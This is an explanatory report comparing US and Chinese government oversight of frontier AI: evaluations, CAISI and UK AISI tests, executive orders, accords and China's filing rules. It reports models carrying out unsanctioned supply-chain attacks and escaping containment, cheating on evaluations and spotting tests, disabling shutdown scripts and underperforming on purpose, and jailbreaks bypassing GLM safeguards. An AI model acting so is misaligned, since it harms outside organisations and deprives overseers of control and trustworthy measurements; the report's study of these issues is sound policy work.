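# Who will lead government oversight of AI risk: the United States and China, or global coordination

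## What governments test for, and what it means to lead

In 2023 the British government set up an institute to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. The United States created a testing body too, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other governments have followed. Nobody has settled who will lead this work. The United States and China, home to nearly all the developers of these models, could set the terms through their national bodies and direct talks. In September 2026 those talks produced a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The terms could also come from arrangements open to many states, such as a United Nations scientific panel, a network of national testing bodies, summit declarations, or the law of a market as large as the European Union.

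### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer expert questions in science and work through long tasks on a computer. No agreed number separates frontier models from the rest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a 2026 World Internet Conference report by a Chinese writing team with one of its three leads at Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computing power. An official therefore cannot tell from a model's specifications whether a rule ought to apply, so somebody has to test the model.

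Government testing has concentrated on cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. This is a narrower set of harms than the wider debate covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, also discusses fraud, manipulation and the labour market. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as the British body is now called, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

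Cyberattack is the easiest of these to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Biology is harder because a tester cannot carry out a biological attack to see whether the model's advice was good. Models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. Given the practical barriers to making biological weapons, it remains substantially uncertain how much this adds to the real danger, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

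Loss of control means that an AI system does things its operators have not sanctioned and cannot readily stop. Testers examine whether a model can copy itself to other machines or break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which they run it. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. During one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, and in October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

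### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published the results one week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Testers first need access to a model. Sometimes they get it before the public does, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They tested Kimi K3 after its release, and the way it was hosted limited them to some of their cyber tests. For the closed American models in the comparison, they had versions with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot get. This matters because a model may refuse a task it can do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

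One set of tasks, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, progressing from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target machine. Another task, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get through it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

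On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight cyber model in June (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, running arbitrary code, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44% would fit that result, by a standard binomial calculation.

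To compare models across many tests, UK AISI and CAISI borrow from Item Response Theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. On their scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

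The last step is to judge the results. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. They added that the simulated network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path for the attacker. They did not name a threshold at which Moonshot should have held the model back. A threshold is the level of capability or harm at which a duty begins, such as a duty to test, report or withhold. The World Internet Conference wants thresholds in place before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. For now, companies mostly write their own. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary.

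Thresholds also depend on reliable measurements, and the measurements have become less reliable. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power, so two honest laboratories could report different results for the same model.

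### Where the models, computers and chips are

Using a database of notable models up to August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, so the American government has far fewer firms to oversee than the Chinese government does.

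How far the Chinese models trail depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps between four and 14 months. Government testers got similar results in 2026:

| Tester | Chinese models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
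| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI (2026) stated the lag for DeepSeek's model directly. The figures for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, are based on the release dates of the American models that CAISI (2026) judged equal to it. The cyber gap was six to ten months in 2025 and has since narrowed, though UK AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps at the frontier.

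Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but the government testers placed it well behind the leading American models in cyberattack. These findings are compatible because building the visible part of a website and breaking into a network are different skills, and a safety threshold for cyberattack concerns the second. More recently, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.

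Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the two countries' top models in Stanford University's annual index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3% in October. For an overseer who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will spread, the gap in months is more useful than these percentages. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about 6% below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a fortnight earlier. But OpenAI's o4-mini had already reached 144.9 in April, so the same gap was also more than seven months.

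The gap in computing power is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, by another Epoch AI count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main hope for domestic chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia. The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

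Neither the United States nor China makes its chips alone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but Haver Analytics expects any significant shift of production to take several years. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead in the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and Japan supplies silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals. These roles, set out in an anonymous, undated chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, give the smaller states influence. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory. IFP, an American think tank that favours tight export controls, attributes China's trouble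 in making chips at scale to American and allied limits on chipmaking equipment.

### What it can mean to lead

People who say that a country leads on AI oversight may mean that it acted first, as Britain did. By February 2024 its institute had begun testing models before their release, although the only frontier developer based in the country was Google DeepMind, a London company with an American owner. Acting first gives a country experience and a place in international discussions, but it does not oblige anyone else to do anything.

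Leading can also mean writing the standards that others adopt. In April 2024 UK AISI published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. A government that uses another's tools and test tasks also adopts some of its judgments about which dangers to test for and how much computing power to give a model during a test. A state can lead in this way without having a frontier developer, but it needs skilled staff and models to practise on.

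The third meaning is the power to stop a release. Britain and the United States, perhaps the two governments with the most experience of testing, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, its parameters, by 27 July. Neither government had authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company. Once a model's weights are public, there is little anyone can do, because people who run it on their own computers can get around its safeguards, as CAISI points out about GLM-5.2. States in the chip supply chain can slow the training of future models by withholding machines or memory, but they cannot recall a model that already exists.

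Different states can hold these powers, so two-power leadership and global coordination can coexist. Washington and Beijing could keep the decision over releases while a wider group writes the tests. One arrangement could also lead to the other. A bargain between the two powers might later open to more states, or they might base a bargain on standards from a wider group. Worse outcomes are also possible. Two blocs could form and reject each other's tests, or governments could go on publishing assessments that developers are free to ignore.

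### Five questions for any arrangement

Names and membership lists reveal little about what an arrangement can do. The answers to five questions reveal more.

1. Who gets access to the model? It matters whether testers get in before release, and whether they can switch off the safeguards.
2. Who sets the threshold? If the developer does, a government may measure an ability accurately and still have no say over how much of it is too much.
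3. Who can compel a developer to hand over a model, fix it or hold it back? A voluntary agreement may bring very good access, and the developer can end it.
4. Who learns the result? It may stay with the developer and one government, go to a circle of allies, or reach everyone. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
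5. Which states are bound? An arrangement that covers every country except the one where a developer works leaves that developer free, and one between the United States and China alone would cover nearly all of today's frontier models while giving the other states that live with them no vote.

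## How the United States reviews frontier models

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a frontier model before release. Testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies, a June 2026 executive order that kept participation optional, and an accord that six companies signed in September. The government also has older powers it can use against developers, and it used one against Anthropic in June 2026.

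### The testing body in the Commerce Department

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST writes guidance that companies are mostly free to ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to their models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the center's focus on security and model evaluation but said lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

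In autumn 2026 the center's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of its published assessments carry the earlier name, CAISI. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it the industry's main government contact for testing. It negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially those involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors.

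Five large developers have now agreed to give CAISI access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, on similar terms. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the three newcomers agreed to supply models with limited or no guardrails. Other parts of the government take part through a task force called TRAINS, which has not disclosed which benchmarks it intends to use.

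Testing models for nuclear weapons risks needs a separate arrangement because much of what a tester must know is secret by law. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has the cleared staff to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the agency had been assessing its models since the previous year, and that together they had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, which was right 96% of the time in early tests. The public learns little about how models performed in the classified tests. This is probably unavoidable, since a detailed result could itself indicate what a bomb builder still needs to know.

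CAISI is small for its workload. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

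### What CAISI still publishes

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about the reported pause, objecting on grounds of competition as well as safety. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's edge in AI.

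The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. Its news list, kept by NIST, includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the reported order: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. The list also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The latest item is a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

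CAISI published a joint pre-release test of an American model with the British in 2024, but the model assessments it has listed since being renamed in 2025 all concern Chinese developers. The public now sees results for American models mainly as comparisons for Chinese ones. A foreign government will therefore learn less from CAISI about the dangers of the newest American model than about those of Chinese models.

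### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's work on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good example of these reports. Since the weights were public, CAISI needed no agreement with the developer. It downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, with the settings that Z.ai recommends. To rule out mistakes in the set-up, it first reproduced the results that Z.ai had reported on two public tests. It then ran nine benchmarks and compared the model with American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

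| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | turn a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | solve hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fix reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
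| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese model matches the American ones on science and mathematics questions, but strong models now score so close to the maximum on those tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. It trails the American models in software and cyberattack. A reader who looked only at the exam-style tests would conclude that China had caught up, which may partly explain why published estimates of the gap differ so much.

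Z.ai had described the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar amounts of text to reach an answer. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained on its questions, but Z.ai cannot rerun it to check the result. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and limits on answer length. The two sides may also have measured different things, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting, while Z.ai compared the models at roughly equal amounts of text.

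A more serious objection to the comparison is that the American models ran without their system-level safeguards, as they did in the Kimi K3 test. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards but can strip out GLM-5.2's refusals, so the scores are a poor guide to what that attacker can get from each model. In capabilities an attacker can actually use, GLM-5.2 is closer to the American frontier than the table implies.

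CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused in up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks presented without malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test measured only compliance and level of detail, not accuracy.

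The successor, GLM-5.3, came out on 14 August, and CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Anthropic researchers, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution, though it fits what CAISI had found about GLM-5.2. Both of CAISI's GLM reports appeared about a month after the model they assessed, which is too late to affect a release, though they can still warn network defenders.

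### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders of important software. Mythos and a cyber model from OpenAI effectively reshaped the Trump administration's approach to AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

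Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, but the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

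The first step is a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it. The agencies must then set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, decides whether a particular model qualifies, in consultation with other national security officials. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes these roles.

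A developer can ask the government whether its model counts. If it does, the developer may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the wider release, under rules that protect confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose trusted partners together, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use the time to repair their systems. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline at every stage. Taking part does not give the NSA the right to stop the release once the 30 days end.

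The threshold covers only cyberattacks. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, although CAISI tests for biological risk under its own agreements. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to pass it and attackers from learning from its contents. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from seeing where the agencies set the threshold, so another country could not tell whether a model that Washington had passed would also meet its own standard.

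One agency also seems to hold formal authority while another does the daily work. The order gives the decision to the NSA, but the Commerce Department manages a voluntary review that it has already used for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have privately encouraged such oversight. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition.

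Lawyers who advise the industry expect the arrangement to last. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes that it creates significant institutions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. If companies follow that advice, early review could become normal practice without a statute, but only while they think it benefits them.

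### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter ordering the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5, and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. The administration feared that the models could be used in cyberattacks and by the intelligence services of countries like China and Russia. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which drew on a Reuters account of the letter.

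American export law was written to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. It can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so it can cover chatbot use within the country. Online services seldom know their customers' citizenship, which probably explains why an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans as well.

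The episode shows that the government can force a developer to withhold a model, at least for a time, without a new law from Congress. But the power is badly suited to safety. It depends on who might get the model abroad, and does not cover a model that endangers Americans at home or escapes its operators' control during testing. Officials can use it without publishing a threshold or their test results, and they cannot use it to restrict an open-weight model from China.

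The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an unnamed legal expert worried that other developers would have little reason to voluntarily hand over their next model if the government took such drastic action based on tests that Anthropic believed were inaccurate. The risk is real, but a company that has seen a competitor shut down may instead prefer to have officials on its side before a launch. Curi's report that Commerce had reviewed models from three leading developers by October suggests that developers kept cooperating.

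The restriction did not keep Anthropic's later models off the market. The company released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

### The September accord and its deadlines

Over the summer several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

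Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
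- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

This resembles how a large bank or listed company checks its accounts. It can reveal when a firm fails to follow its own procedures, but it does not establish whether those procedures are strict enough, since each company sets its own and the accord contains no common limit on model capabilities.

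On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Michael. It has 120 days to do its work, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Kupor has suggested that the task force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

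The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor even if the auditor reports a year later.

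The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it morally binding. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Companies still face pressure from bad publicity, possible investor lawsuits, and the displeasure of a president whose Commerce Department has already forced one developer to withdraw its models. Kupor and other officials emphasize the lawsuits. They argue that outside audits and reports to the board have severe consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. A company that told shareholders its controls were sound while its auditor said otherwise could be in legal trouble. But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company that honestly disclosed that a model was dangerous and released it anyway might not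 break any securities rule.

### Voluntary terms or a law

The administration's main argument is about speed. Kupor told Axios that the worst thing the government could do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that then had unintended consequences. He thinks rigid legislation could be obsolete almost at once. He also said that nobody in the administration disagreed with the president about the goal of winning. Voluntary terms also have a practical advantage. Testers learn most when a developer gives them a model without safeguards and engineers to explain it, and a company that is fighting the government in court will offer as little as it can. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

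Critics point out that a company can withdraw from review whenever its interests change. They also doubt that CAISI can give independent advice while it has no permanent leader and reports informally to the White House. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The Associated Press compared AI with cars, for which government researchers run crash tests, publish the results and prescribe national standards. Some of the companies also want a stronger tester. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would help it test models but would not by itself let it force companies to act.

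Kupor's objection is a good one against a law that sets a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a score on one benchmark, but weaker against a law that only imposes duties on developers. Congress could require developers to submit their strongest models for testing and report serious incidents, and let an agency set the tests and thresholds and revise them as models change. The June order already uses this design, with a benchmark that the agencies are supposed to maintain over time, but participation is voluntary. Keeping developers' cooperation is therefore a better argument for a voluntary system than flexibility is. A law would also need a competent agency to carry it out, which would be hard to fund on $10 million a year.

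The United States can share test results with other governments and describe what six companies have pledged, but under the present terms it cannot guarantee that any of them will submit its next model for review. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Its duties therefore include resisting some of the rules that other governments might want to base on its measurements.

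## How China reviews frontier models

China, unlike the United States, has a regulator whose ordinary job includes deciding whether an AI service may open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees the internet and data, has had this power over chatbots since August 2023. Its published tests mostly concern the answers a model gives and reveal little about whether the model could break into a network or help someone build a weapon.

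### How a public service gets cleared

The CAC applies a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures, to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which plainly include general chatbots, have to go through the CAC. According to AppInChina's commercial guide, *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a developer needs a full filing if it trained or fine-tuned its own model or runs one independently. Companies that build an application on somebody else's filed model have a simpler process.

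A full filing begins with the developer testing its own service or paying an outside firm to test it. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists the checks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The committee writes technical requirements, and the CAC enforces the rules that rely on them.

The developer starts with the training data and must reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or harmful. It also assesses the security of the chips and software underneath the model. Then it puts questions to the model from three banks:

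| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The third bank is there to stop developers from passing by having their models refuse anything political. TC260 advises developers on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor.

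After the tests, the developer sends its assessment report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. The provincial office passes the file to Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the coming US–China talks, describes this filing as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI. A developer cannot lawfully open its service to the public unless the CAC accepts its filing. Once a service is running, regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend it.

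The pass marks limit how many bad answers a model can give, but they set no level of skill in hacking or biology at which the CAC would reject it. TC260 tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks but sets no test for them. These risks include AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons.

### Acceptable answers and dangerous abilities

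A content test checks whether a model gives forbidden answers, while a capability test checks what it can do when testers push it as hard as possible, preferably with its safeguards off. A model can do well on a content test and still be dangerous. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests but none of the browser attacks presented without malicious framing.

The pass marks are also suited to regulating content. A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. A regulator might accept that rate for offensive or inaccurate text, but a model that gave usable weapons instructions one in every ten times it was asked would be a serious danger.

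The filing system also has gaps for internal use and releases abroad. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything. The measures do not clearly cover model weights that a company posts online for download outside China, which is how many of the strongest Chinese models reach users abroad.

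No other rule fills these gaps by requiring testing. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly, according to a summary of Zhang's interview in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This is close to the voluntary American arrangement.

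### The Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese document that deals most directly with frontier dangers. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024. TC260 published version 2.0 in 2025 with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. That version covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

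Version 2.0 of the framework introduced five risk grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The same model could therefore get a low grade in a video game and a much higher one in a power station. The threshold in the American order of June 2026 instead depends on the model's cyber ability, regardless of where it is used. Grading by use makes sense for a hospital regulator but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model before release, when nobody knows all its future uses.

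TC260 warned in 2025 that society could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training an AI model inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 was particularly concerned that extremists could obtain such knowledge through models that look up outside documents while answering. It proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data, which should help but would not stop a model from retrieving the same material from outside documents.

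To guard against loss of control, version 2.0 recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures could work for a service on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that other people run. TC260 recognised that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its main proposal was to assess more rigorously how security flaws spread from one model to the next.

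Version 2.0 of the framework is voluntary. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance from America's NIST, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards it would need. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. By then it had already finished other standards, including some on labelling AI-generated content, a longstanding interest of the CAC.

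TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, and the section on models appears to reflect the summer's incidents. The framework describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. It mentions reports of models disabling a shutdown script, deliberately performing worse after noticing a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

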